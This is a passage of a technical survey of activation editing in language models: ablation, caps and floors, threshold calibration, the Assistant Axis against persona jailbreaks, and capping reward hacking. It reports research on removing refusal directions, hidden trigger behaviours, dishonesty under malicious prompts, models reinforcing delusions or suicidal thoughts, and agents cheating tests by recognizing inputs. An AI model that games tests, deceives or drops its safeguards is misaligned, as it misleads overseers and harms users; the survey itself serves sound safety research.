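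Additive steering can benefit from a similar correction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B towards shorter answers made it easier to trick into giving harmful answers, although brevity has no obvious connection with safety. Correcting along a single direction reduced this side effect and kept the answers short. Correcting along more directions did not improve safety further and sometimes weakened the intended effect.

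### Where cleaning fails

Cleaning can't help when the unwanted and benign behaviors share a feature. In the warmth example, the politeness direction is also v, because polite replies differ from code by 3v. Cleaning v against it gives v − (v·v)v = 0, so nothing remains to ablate. With real data, noise would make the two estimates differ slightly, and the formula would leave a very short vector. Scaling that vector to length one and ablating it would remove an arbitrary direction determined by noise and leave the flattery largely intact.

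A poor estimate of the benign direction can cause errors even when the features are separate. Suppose that the benign examples contain some of the target, so the researcher protects g = 0.6t + 0.8b instead of b. The dot product of g and v is 0.96, and cleaning v against g gives 0.8t − 0.6b. This direction contains as much of b as v did, but with the opposite sign. Ablating it turns the benign state 10b into 6.4b + 4.8t, so an edit meant to remove flattery adds it to replies that had none.

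Subtracting only part of the overlap can correct for this. Wang and colleagues use the formula

v_clean = v − λ(v·g)g,

where λ is now the share of the overlap to remove, from 0 to 1. In the toy example, λ = 0.78 gives exactly t after scaling. With real features we don't know t, so the only way to choose λ is to try several values and measure both behaviours.

Wang and colleagues found that with full cleaning, Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At λ = 0.8 it discussed the question but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave normal instructions. But lowering λ also made the models comply with more harmful requests, quickly in some models and only slightly in Llama-2-13B. They suggest that the fish question activates a feature for violence that harmful requests also activate. If so, removing more or less of that feature only moves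 the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that amplified several refusal directions pointing different ways. False refusals rose together with warranted ones, in much the same way for every direction. Directions with little overlap may therefore still act through the same mechanism in later layers. If so, removing one direction's component from another would not separate their effects.

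The model's own features can also partly overlap, even when v is exactly t. Suppose that t·b = 0.6, and let c be the part of t at right angles to b, scaled to length one, so that t = 0.8c + 0.6b. Ablating t damages benign states, as before. Ablating c leaves them alone, but it turns the target state 10t into 6b, so a flattering reply becomes an agreeing one.

The solution is to read the state along one vector and change it along another, as LEACE does:

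h′ = h − (c·h / c·t) t.

For the state 10t, c·h is 8 and c·t is 0.8, so the formula subtracts 10t and leaves zero. For the state 10b, c·h is zero, so nothing changes. This edit needs good estimates of both features, and it becomes more sensitive to errors when they are nearly parallel. If t·b were 0.96, c·t would be only 0.28, and any error in c·h would be about 3.6 times as large in the edit.

Another option is to make a separate edit for each context. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that false refusals in Llama-3.1-8B took a different form in each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, while warranted refusals followed much the same direction in every task. The cosine between the average false-refusal direction and the general refusal direction was 0.41. Ablating the general direction cut false refusals from 55 to 25 per cent,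 but it cut warranted ones even more, from 65 to 20 per cent. Task-specific edits eliminated false refusals but still cut warranted ones by more than half, to 30 per cent.

### When full ablation costs little

However, researchers have often ablated a direction without noticeable harm. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 chat models before and after removing a refusal direction. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores on MMLU, science questions and school maths problems changed by at most 1.5 points, and some rose. Most changes in the other models were also small enough to be due to chance. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on the maths problems.

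In contrast, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest of each family and by up to 5.9 points in the smaller ones. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are similar to requests a model might refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited model suggested reasons for the secrecy. The removed direction apparently also had a benign use, helping the model push back against a false assumption. The drop is small for the test as a whole, but it may be concentrated in questions of this kind.

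Ablation did little damage on the other tests partly because of how the directions were selected. Arditi and colleagues chose from many candidate directions and rejected any whose ablation changed the model's output on harmless prompts by more than a set limit. Wang and colleagues applied a similar filter. Their results show that a direction with few side effects often exists, but ablating one chosen without such a check could do much more damage.

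Ablation also does little harm when benign states have coordinates close to zero, because it then barely moves them. This probably explains why it did less harm than additive steering in the same study. On Llama 3 8B's own answers to ordinary requests, ablation raised the prediction loss from 0.195 to 0.213. Subtracting the full difference in means from every state raised it to 0.441, because this pushed benign states far below their usual coordinates.

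Ablation also does less damage when the removed direction overlaps little with the features that a task needs. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined whether removing a refusal direction would damage moral judgement. Only a tenth of the direction's length (one per cent of its squared length) lay in the subspace that represented moral concepts. The score on 48 forced-choice moral scenarios hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). However, small components can still matter. Two-step reasoning depends on the J-lens components, which make up only a small part of each state.

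How much harm an edit appears to do also depends on the tests. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that the side effects of steering several safety-related behaviours stayed below 2 per cent on reasoning tests. On social behaviours (such as sycophancy and treating the model as a person) and normative judgement, they exceeded 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 per cent in the other models. A researcher who used only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

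Frank's experiments show how much the damage from ablation can vary between models. In three of the four models tested, removing the political direction reduced evasive answers and raised the share of accurate ones from 46.9 to 53.1 per cent. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but gave false answers instead, such as describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Of its answers, 39 per cent described the wrong event, another 20 per cent gave the wrong date and only 1 per cent were accurate.

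Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's factual knowledge is entangled with the direction that triggers censorship. This is plausible, because editing the model along a safety direction produced no wrong events. But the edits to Qwen3-8B went well beyond full ablation. Their strengths ranged from 2, which reflects the coordinate, to 20, which makes it 19 times as large in the opposite direction. Some of the false answers may therefore come from extreme coordinates rather than from losing the feature. The false answers persisted after cleaning, but the protected abilities didn't include knowledge of history, so either a shared feature or a mixed direction could explain this.

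## The one-sided cap and how it differs from full ablation

A cap sets an upper limit τ on the coordinate p = v·h and leaves every state below the limit alone:

h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)v.

The cap sets the coordinate along v to the smaller of p and τ. The state (5, 0, 2) from the running example has p = 3, so a cap at τ = 2 subtracts (p − τ)v = v and gives (4.4, −0.8, 2). A cap at τ = 4 changes nothing because p is already below τ.

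A floor sets a lower limit instead:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − p)v.

A floor sets the new coordinate to the larger of p and τ, so a floor at 4 moves the running state to (5.6, 0.8, 2). A floor at τ along v is the same edit as a cap at −τ along −v. Reversing the direction but keeping the threshold at 4 would cap a coordinate of −3 at 4, which does nothing. Full ablation doesn't have this problem, since v and −v give the same result.

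### Caps that are really floors

The "activation capping" of Lu and colleagues sets a lower limit on the coordinate p. Their formula is h − v·min(p − τ, 0). If p is below τ, the minimum is negative, and subtracting it raises the coordinate to τ. They needed a lower limit because their axis points towards the assistant persona, and the model drifts from that persona when the coordinate falls. They note in a footnote that replacing min with max gives an upper limit. Using an upper limit on this axis, as the name "capping" suggests, would restrict how assistant-like the model can be and would not prevent persona drift.

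Later papers use "cap" for both upper and lower limits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an upper limit. The paper's direction points towards reward hacking (scoring well on a task's tests without doing the task), so high values are unwanted. It calls the opposite edit a floor. The "stabilizing cap" in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) is a lower limit. Because usage varies, it is safest to check which way the direction points and which side of the threshold triggers the edit.

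### The nearest point of a half-space

The states whose coordinate p is zero form a plane through the origin (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions). Full ablation moves each state to the nearest point on that plane. The states whose coordinate is at most τ form a half-space, which is the plane p = τ and everything on one side of it. A cap moves each state to the nearest point in that half-space.

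The cap moves each state to the nearest point whose coordinate along v is at most τ. A state already within this limit stays where it is. For a state above the limit, the coordinate p must fall by at least p − τ, and the shortest way to lower it is to move straight along v, as in full ablation. Control engineers use the same formula to correct a machine's commands. *PoSafeNet* (2026) derives it for a controller whose command must satisfy a safety limit, so that safe commands pass through unchanged.

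Capping a state a second time at the same threshold has no further effect, so a cap is easy to apply at many layers. In the toy model, the embedding and the two layers add 1.4, 0.2 and 1.4 to the coordinate. A cap at 1 after each addition leaves a final coordinate of 1, and the coordinate would still be at most 1 after fifty more capped layers. Partial-strength ablation instead shrinks the coordinate further each time it is applied. As with full ablation, a single early edit isn't enough, because a cap after the embedding alone would leave a final coordinate of 2.6. Lu and colleagues also found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

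The table applies several edits to the warmth example from the previous section, with a hostile reply added at −2.

| Edit | Hostile (−2) | Code (0) | Cool (2) | Polite (3) | Friendly (4) | Flattering (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cap at 5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A cap at zero matches full ablation only for positive coordinates. A cap at 5 preserves every difference among the benign replies and erases only differences above 5, where a slightly flattering reply and an extremely flattering one both end at 5.

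A cap can move a coordinate further than full ablation does. At τ = −8, it would move the running state's coordinate by 11, while full ablation moves it by 3. Meek and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 down to −16, which is less extreme if ordinary text has negative coordinates along the direction they used. But once the threshold is below every coordinate that occurs, the cap edits every token and becomes the reset to a constant described earlier, with c = τ.

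### Why a cap cannot be folded into the weights

Full ablation multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, so one can build it into the weights. A cap can't be written as a fixed matrix, even with a constant added. With a threshold of τ = 2, for example, capping coordinates of 1 and 3 gives 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but capping their sum of 4 gives 2. Multiplying by a fixed matrix would give the same total either way.

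In the toy model, a weight edit would fail because the amount the second layer can add depends on what other components have already written to the stream, and modified output weights cannot adjust for that. To keep the coordinate from exceeding 2, the layer can add only 0.4 if the stream is already at 1.6, but it can add its full 1.4 if the stream is at 0.2.

A single added ReLU neuron could implement the cap. It would take the dot product of the state with v, subtract τ, output zero if the result is negative, and write the output along −v. However, it would need the state before normalization, while ordinary neurons receive it afterward. In practice, researchers run the cap as extra code at each chosen layer.

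The cap also affects training differently from full ablation. Its derivative is the identity matrix I below the threshold and I − vvᵀ above it, so the gradient passes back unchanged for a token below the threshold and loses its component along v for a token above it. The subspace projection in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* blocks the removed directions for every token on every training pass. Under a cap, earlier layers can still learn to use v within the permitted range. Training doesn't push them to write less of v once they are past the limit, so the excess may remain if someone later removes the cap.

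The direction v can still be trained through the cap, because both the size and the direction of the edit depend on v. Meek and colleagues trained one vector this way, starting from a random direction with the threshold fixed at −8. They rewarded the capped model for sentences that decline to cheat and penalized it for sentences that commit to cheating. Only tokens whose coordinate along v is above the threshold contribute to this training. The low threshold probably helped, since most coordinates along a random direction would start above −8.

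### Well-separated groups and overlapping ones

If individual tokens in the warmth example have normally distributed coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 3 for benign tokens and 7 for unwanted ones, then a cap at 5 is two standard deviations above the benign mean. It changes about 2.3 per cent of benign tokens and lowers their coordinates by 0.37 on average. The average squared change over all benign tokens is 0.006, compared with 10 for full ablation and 1 for a reset to the benign mean.

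A small share of tokens can still touch nearly every reply. In a polite reply of 300 tokens, the cap would change about seven.

The cap lowers the average coordinate of the unwanted tokens from 7 to about 5, near the top of the benign range, rather than to zero or the benign average. If a coordinate of 5 still causes flattery, the cap has failed, and lowering it to 3 would change half of all benign tokens.

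Now suppose that the unwanted tokens average 4 instead of 7.

| Threshold | Benign tokens changed (mean 3) | Unwanted tokens changed (mean 7) | Unwanted tokens changed (mean 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 100.0% | 97.7% |

When the coordinate averages 3 on benign tokens and 4 on unwanted ones, a cap at 5 leaves almost all benign tokens unchanged but lowers the unwanted average only to 3.92. A cap at 2 changes nearly all the unwanted tokens, but it also changes 84 per cent of the benign ones. The averages become 1.92 for benign tokens and 1.99 for unwanted ones, so the cap comes close to setting the coordinate to a constant. No threshold between 2 and 5 works well, because the coordinate doesn't separate the two groups well enough.

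Meek and colleagues give three reasons for preferring a cap to additive steering: the changes are small, they affect few tokens, and the model's states stay within a narrower range, so there is less to check. The first two reasons hold only if the threshold is above most benign states. Meek and colleagues also note that reducing the variation along v could harm performance over a long run, though they saw no sign of this.

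A cap doesn't correct a badly estimated direction either. In the earlier example, v = 0.8t + 0.6b mixed flattery t with agreement b. The benign state 10b has a coordinate of 6, so a cap at 5 turns it into 9.4b − 0.8t. The cap does much less damage than full ablation did, but it still edits a benign state unnecessarily. The flattering state 10t has a coordinate of 8 and becomes 7.6t − 1.8b, so about three quarters of the flattery remains.

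### Limits on several directions

Capping two directions one after the other can push the activation back above the first limit if the angle between the directions is obtuse. For example, let u = (1, 0, 0) and w = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), whose dot product is −0.6, and let both limits be 2.

| Step | State | Coordinate along u | Coordinate along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 6, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Cap u | (2, 6, 1) | 2 | 3.6 |
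| Then cap w | (2.96, 4.72, 1) | 2.96 | 2 |
| Nearest state within both limits | (2, 4, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Because u and w point partly against each other, subtracting some of one raises the coordinate along the other. After both caps, the coordinate along u is almost back where it started. If the angle between u and w is acute, both coordinates stay within their limits, but the edit removes more than necessary. For example, with a dot product of +0.6, both coordinates at 3 and both limits at 2, capping u and then w leaves 1.76 along u and 2 along w.

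Using an orthonormal basis, the standard remedy for subspace projection, doesn't solve this. It would replace w with (0, 1, 0), which no longer represents the concept to be limited. Capping the coordinate along that direction at 2 gives (2, 2, 1), whose coordinate along w is 0.4, far below the limit.

Repeating the caps works. In this example, each further round multiplies the excess along u by 0.36, so it falls from 0.96 to 0.35 and then to 0.12. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses the general version of this method for another purpose. The method repeatedly moves a point to the nearest point in a half-space it is not yet in. This converges to a point inside all the half-spaces, if one exists, though not always the one closest to the start.

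With two directions, one can also solve directly for the amounts to subtract. Subtracting au + bw lowers the coordinate along u by a − 0.6b and the coordinate along w by b − 0.6a. Both must fall by 1, which gives a = b = 2.5 and the state (2, 4, 1). If one of the amounts is negative, capping the other direction alone is enough.

A cap and a floor on the same direction keep the coordinate within a band. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, define the band with a linear probe that scores an attribute such as toxicity or sentiment. If the probe converts the dot product to a probability with the usual logistic function, limiting the probability also limits the dot product. For example, a probability of at most 0.75 means a dot product of at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Their edit leaves a state inside the band unchanged and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings it back in. They prove that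 the edited state always lies in the band, but this guarantee extends to the generated text only under strict further assumptions, including that the probe's score for a state matches the attribute of the finished text.

### Limits on the cosine

Whether a cap on the coordinate p changes a state depends on the state's length as well as its direction. The state (10, 0, 4) points the same way as the running state but has a coordinate of 6 instead of 3, so a cap at 4 changes only the longer one. Without the cap, the next component would receive the same input from both states, because it normalizes them first. A limit on the cosine, p/|h|, is therefore closer to what the model uses.

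Moving the state along v until its cosine with v falls to κ gives a new coordinate of κr/√(1 − κ²), where r is the length of the remainder. In the running example, r is √20 ≈ 4.47, so a cosine limit of 0.4 lowers the coordinate from 3 to 1.95. The same limit lowers the longer state's coordinate from 6 to 3.90.

The same reasoning applies to edits that restore a state's original length. *DIAL* (2026) controls how closely a model follows an instruction such as "Keep it short". For each token it computes a direction and a threshold, applies a floor, and then optionally rescales the result. In the running example, a floor at 4 lengthens the state from 5.39 to 6, and rescaling it to its original length lowers the coordinate to 3.59, below the floor. Rescaling leaves the cosine at 0.67, so the next component receives the same input either way. It changes only how much weight the state has relative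 to what later layers add. *DIAL* learns how much of the length to restore, and the best amount differed between model families.

Kutsyk and Zieliński use a cosine floor as a training penalty. They study models with hidden behaviours, such as one that answers in French whenever a secret trigger appears, and train a small set of extra weights to make the model describe its behaviour when asked. This training pushes the states towards the behaviour's direction, which can make the model speak French instead of saying that it sometimes does. They therefore add a penalty proportional to

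max(0, τ − cos(h, s)),

where s is a direction that separates describing a behaviour in coherent English from carrying it out. They subtract an average state from h first, so the long common mean doesn't dominate the cosine. Unlike a true floor, the penalty discourages low values without ruling them out.

In the French example, at the same point in training, 16.6 per cent of answers described the behaviour in clear English with the penalty and 5.2 per cent did without it. With a stronger push towards the behaviour, the figures were 30.6 per cent with the penalty and 1.4 per cent without it.

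Applying a floor to the coordinate at inference, with no extra training, was much less useful. Strong additive steering towards the behaviour made 99.8 per cent of answers French. Adding the floor cut this to 1.8 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent of answers then gave a clear description. Keeping the coordinate out of the unwanted range wasn't enough to produce the wanted answer. This comparison covers one behaviour in one model.

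### Jumping to a target and mirroring

Some edits use a threshold to decide whether to act but then move the state past it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) introduced two such edits. Both use directions that point towards a wanted trait, such as honesty, so they act on coordinates below a boundary m.

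Steering to a target projection sets every coordinate p below the boundary m to a fixed target value. Mirroring instead adds 2α(m − p) to each of these coordinates, so at α = 1 the coordinate ends as far above the boundary as it was below. The table uses a boundary of 2 and a target of 6.

| Original coordinate | Floor | Target | Mirror, α = 1 | Mirror, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
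| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The target edit is discontinuous at the boundary. It moves a coordinate of 1.9 to 6 but leaves a coordinate of 2.1 unchanged. Mirroring is continuous because its change shrinks to zero at the boundary, but it reverses the order of the states below the boundary, so the least honest of them becomes the most honest. At α = 0.5, mirroring is exactly a floor, raising every coordinate below the boundary to the boundary.

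Herbster and colleagues compared both edits with additive steering in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model a malicious system prompt with instructions to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and had another model score the replies from 0 to 100. They also measured how each edit affected the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Condition | Honesty | Compassion | MMLU with honesty edit | MMLU with compassion edit |
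|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no edit | 93 | 81 | – | – |
| Malicious prompt, no edit | 24 | 25 | – | – |
| Additive steering | 75 | 78 | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 75 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 71 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The unedited model scored 82.2 on MMLU. Mirroring did the least damage but also restored the least honesty and compassion. The target edit for honesty did more damage than additive steering, even though it does not change tokens above the boundary. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the coordinates of ordinary text in Llama lie around or below the honesty boundary. That boundary separates honest replies from dishonest ones, and multiple-choice questions don't belong to either group. The target edit therefore moved many neutral tokens the full distance, while mirroring barely moved those near the boundary.

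The honesty target was 36 standard deviations above the honest mean. These are standard deviations of whole-reply averages, which vary much less than single-token values, but the target was probably still far outside the normal range. The mirror strength was 4, so a state one unit below the boundary ended seven units above it. The lowest strength tested was 1, so the study doesn't show how well a plain floor would have worked.

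Much of the benefit came from editing activations in the prompt as well as the reply. With either method, honesty reached only 42 when the reply alone was edited. The edits may therefore work largely by weakening the malicious instruction as the model processes it.

The same honesty direction also worked in other settings. On MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent with the target edit and to 75.5 per cent with mirroring. In Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to their crewmates, editing the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 to 95 per cent with the target edit and to 80 per cent with mirroring. Herbster and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to the impostors' honesty rather than to weaker play. This explanation is more convincing for mirroring, because the target edit had lowered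 the same model's MMLU score by 16 points.

A copy of Llama trained on risky financial advice became broadly misaligned. Using the direction from the original model raised the copy's MASK score from 46.2 per cent to 79.4 per cent with the target edit and 74.6 per cent with mirroring. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent respectively, which left much of the other misbehaviour in place.

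In Qwen3.6-27B, additive steering restored the most honesty (80, compared with 66 for the target edit and 54 for mirroring), while the two threshold edits did better on compassion. The target edit for honesty didn't damage Qwen's general abilities, which suggests that the problem in Llama came from where the boundary lay relative to ordinary text. Checking the threshold added almost no time. Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without an edit, 60.8 with the target edit and 61.3 with mirroring.

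## Setting a threshold and what caps have achieved

A badly placed cap either has no effect or changes the model's output on ordinary text. No formula gives the right threshold in advance, so researchers record the coordinate during benign and unwanted behaviour, pick a few candidate thresholds from the two distributions, and test each one on the running model.

### Finding a threshold

The first step is to collect replies that show the unwanted behaviour and benign replies like those the model will write in use, then plot the coordinates of both groups at each candidate layer. The plots rule out layers where the two distributions largely overlap. Meek and colleagues compared layers by AUROC, the probability that a random example of the unwanted behaviour has a higher coordinate than a random example of the alternative. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.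 They checked every fourth layer and chose layer 35.

Percentiles of the benign distribution are convenient candidate thresholds because they give the share of benign tokens the edit will change. A cap at the 99th percentile changes 1 per cent of benign tokens, and a cap at the 75th changes 25 per cent. For a floor, the corresponding percentiles are the 1st and the 25th. Kutsyk and Zieliński instead use both distributions, setting the cosine floor at each layer halfway between the tails of the two. For example, if nearly all wanted states had cosines above 0.3 and nearly all unwanted ones below 0.1, the floor would be 0.2.

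These percentiles should be computed over single tokens, because a cap edits each token separately. Averages over whole replies vary much less. Suppose that reply averages have a standard deviation of 1, and that the tokens in each reply have a standard deviation of 3 around its average. A cap set 2 above the overall mean is higher than 97.7 per cent of the reply averages, but it changes 26 per cent of the tokens.

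The plot can't settle the threshold by itself, since it doesn't show how later layers respond to the edit. The next step is to run the model with each combination of threshold and layer range, and to measure both the unwanted behaviour and general ability. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Layers capped | Unwanted replies prevented | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8 | 20% | 0 points |
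| Medium | 8 | 55% | 0.5 points |
| Medium | 16 | 50% | 2 points |
| Strict | 8 | 70% | 3 points |
| Strict | 16 | 75% | 9 points |

The medium threshold on 16 layers does worse on both measures than the same threshold on 8 layers. The other four settings form the Pareto frontier, along which preventing more unwanted replies always reduces the model's ability more.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes, for additive steering, setting a limit on lost ability and choosing the setting with the largest effect within that limit. Applying this rule to the table gives the medium threshold on 8 layers for a 1-point limit and the strict threshold on 8 layers for a 4-point limit. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, allowed at most a 5-point drop in valid tool calls and at most a 5-point rise in each kind of quality failure.

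*PRISM* also had two problems that could affect any such search. Two Qwen models never produced the target behaviour in 340 unedited replies, so the search had nothing to reduce and selected no edit. For one of these models, the best strength in the other direction was the highest value tested, so a higher value may work better.

Finally, the chosen setting needs a test on new data. The best of several dozen settings usually owes part of its score to luck.

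### Calibrating the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues published the best-known example of this procedure in January 2026. To build the Assistant Axis, they wrote five system prompts for each of the 275 roles and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They used another model to classify each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. They then computed the axis separately at every layer, using only the replies that fully played the role.

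As a check, they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction among the role vectors ran from roles such as the bard and the ghost to roles such as the evaluator and the consultant, with the default persona near the evaluator end. The cosine between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. The models' personas therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant, and this does not seem to be an artifact of the subtraction.

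To set the threshold, Lu and colleagues took the coordinates of 912,000 replies from each model. Probably few of these were ordinary replies, in which the model answered as itself. The 275 roles account for 330,000. Lu and colleagues had also generated 576,000 replies for 240 character traits, 2,400 for each, half encouraging the trait and half discouraging it. If the set includes all of these, as an appendix implies, at most 6,000 replies were ordinary, less than 1 per cent of the total.

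They tested floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of this set. They also varied the position and size of the block of adjacent layers, using 4, 8 or 16 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama 3.3 70B. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off in both models. The best layers were 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

The 25th percentile is also roughly where the average default reply lies. Lu and colleagues probably counted percentiles down from the Assistant end, since the default persona is near the top of the axis and most role-playing replies should be below it. They also call a threshold at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th in an appendix, which is true for a floor only if the 1st percentile is the higher value. If so, three quarters of the calibration replies lie below the floor. When repeating the procedure, it is better to match the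 floor to the average default reply than to copy the percentage, which depends on how many strange characters the calibration set contains.

### Jailbreaks and capability tests

Lu and colleagues measured harm with 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Unedited models gave harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The same requests without the character led to harmful replies at most 4.5 per cent of the time.

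The floor reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent. Anthropic's *assistant axis* post, a summary for general readers, gives the reduction as roughly 50 per cent. Even with a 60 per cent reduction, between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks would still have worked.

Lu and colleagues measured ability with four tests: IFEval (541 problems on following precise instructions), MMLU Pro (1,400 on general knowledge), GSM8k (1,000 in school maths) and EQ-Bench (171 on emotional intelligence). They included the last because they suspected the floor might weaken "soft skills". At the chosen settings, performance did not fall overall, and some settings raised it slightly on some tests.

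The selection process makes these figures somewhat optimistic. To compare settings, Lu and colleagues added up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also don't describe a separate set of jailbreaks for the final measurement. The large effect on harm is unlikely to be luck, but it could be smaller on new prompts.

Capping along the leading principal component instead of the Assistant Axis prevented fewer harmful replies in both models, so the two directions, though similar, are apparently not interchangeable. That experiment also ran on different software, which by itself lowered test scores by 2 to 3 per cent. A small loss of ability can therefore come from the software unless the edited and unedited models run on the same system.

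### Persona drift in conversation

A model's persona can also change during an ordinary conversation, without a deliberate jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in coding, writing, therapy-like and philosophical conversations of up to 15 turns. The coordinate stayed near the Assistant end throughout the coding conversations, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature lowered it.

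The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on accumulated momentum.

In one case study, a first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the coordinate fell. Requests for practical explanations raised it again over the following turns. Qwen had answered the earlier unethical questions every time, but it eventually refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. With the floor in place, the coordinate never fell. Qwen still accepted the role, but it declined the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

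The other three cases involve vulnerable users:

- A user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The unedited model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The edited one hedged and did not feed the belief.
- A user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and then withdrew from other people. The unedited model promised to be a constant companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide, while the edited one gently recommended contact with others.
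- In the conversation mentioned earlier, in which Llama came to encourage suicidal thoughts, the edited model recognized the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

Each case study is a single conversation with a simulated user. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages to the edited model, so the later messages respond to replies it did not write. They also used the case studies to confirm their choice of setting, so the cases serve more as illustrations than as independent tests.

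### How often the floor acts on ordinary replies

A floor at the average for default replies must raise the coordinate on many tokens in those same replies. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's description of the method as a light-touch edit that acts only when the coordinate leaves its normal range and leaves most behaviour untouched.

Lu and colleagues give no figure for how many. If the coordinates of benign tokens follow a normal distribution, as in the warmth example, the position of the floor determines the answer:

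| Position of the floor | Benign tokens changed | Average rise over all benign tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the benign mean | 50% | 0.40 standard deviations |
| One standard deviation below | 15.9% | 0.08 |
| Two standard deviations below | 2.3% | 0.01 |

The floor on the Assistant Axis is close to the case in the first row, so it probably changes about half of the tokens in an ordinary reply, most of them slightly. This estimate applies to the calibration questions, many of which ask for opinions or personal advice. The floor should act on fewer tokens in coding replies, which have higher coordinates, and on more tokens in therapy-like conversations.

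The capability results therefore concern an edit that makes frequent small changes. It is reassuring that Qwen and Llama performed well despite these changes, but the results don't support the usual argument that caps are safe because they rarely change activations. A floor two standard deviations lower would fit that argument better, though it might also prevent less harm.

### The angel and the demon

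A low coordinate on the Assistant Axis shows that a model is playing some other character, but not which one. Lu and colleagues tested how well the coordinate predicts harmful answers. They had a model answer a harmless question while playing one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question. They used ten harmless questions per role and 440 harmful questions, and compared the coordinate of each of the 2,750 openings with the share of harmful answers that followed. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the coordinate explained 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in that share.

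Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Far from that end, how often the answers were harmful depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

No threshold on this axis can separate the two. Suppose a second direction, at right angles to the axis, represents benevolence. Each state then has two coordinates, one along the axis and one along this second direction.

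| Persona | Before | Floor at 1 on the Assistant Axis | Floor at 0 on benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | (−3, 4) | (1, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Demon | (−3, −4) | (1, −4) | (−3, 0) |

The floor on the Assistant Axis moves the demon and the angel by the same amount and leaves them as far apart in benevolence as before. It makes the demon safer only if a more Assistant-like model is less likely to act on the demon's malevolence. The jailbreak results suggest that this is often the case, but the harmless angel loses as much of its character as the demon does.

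The second floor would restrain only the demon, but it requires a good direction for benevolence. Another option is to use one direction to decide whether to edit and another to make the edit. Meek and colleagues list an existing method of this kind, conditional activation steering, which applies additive steering to a whole reply if the prompt's state is similar enough to a chosen condition direction.

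Losing harmless characters matters more for some uses of the model than for others. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that lowered the coordinate most. A floor could therefore make fiction blander, and none of the four capability tests would detect this.

### Capping reward hacking

In October 2026, Meek and colleagues applied a cap to a different problem, reward hacking by a coding agent. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, which alters the tests so that no correct program can pass them all. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. An attempt could last 120 turns and typically took about three hours.

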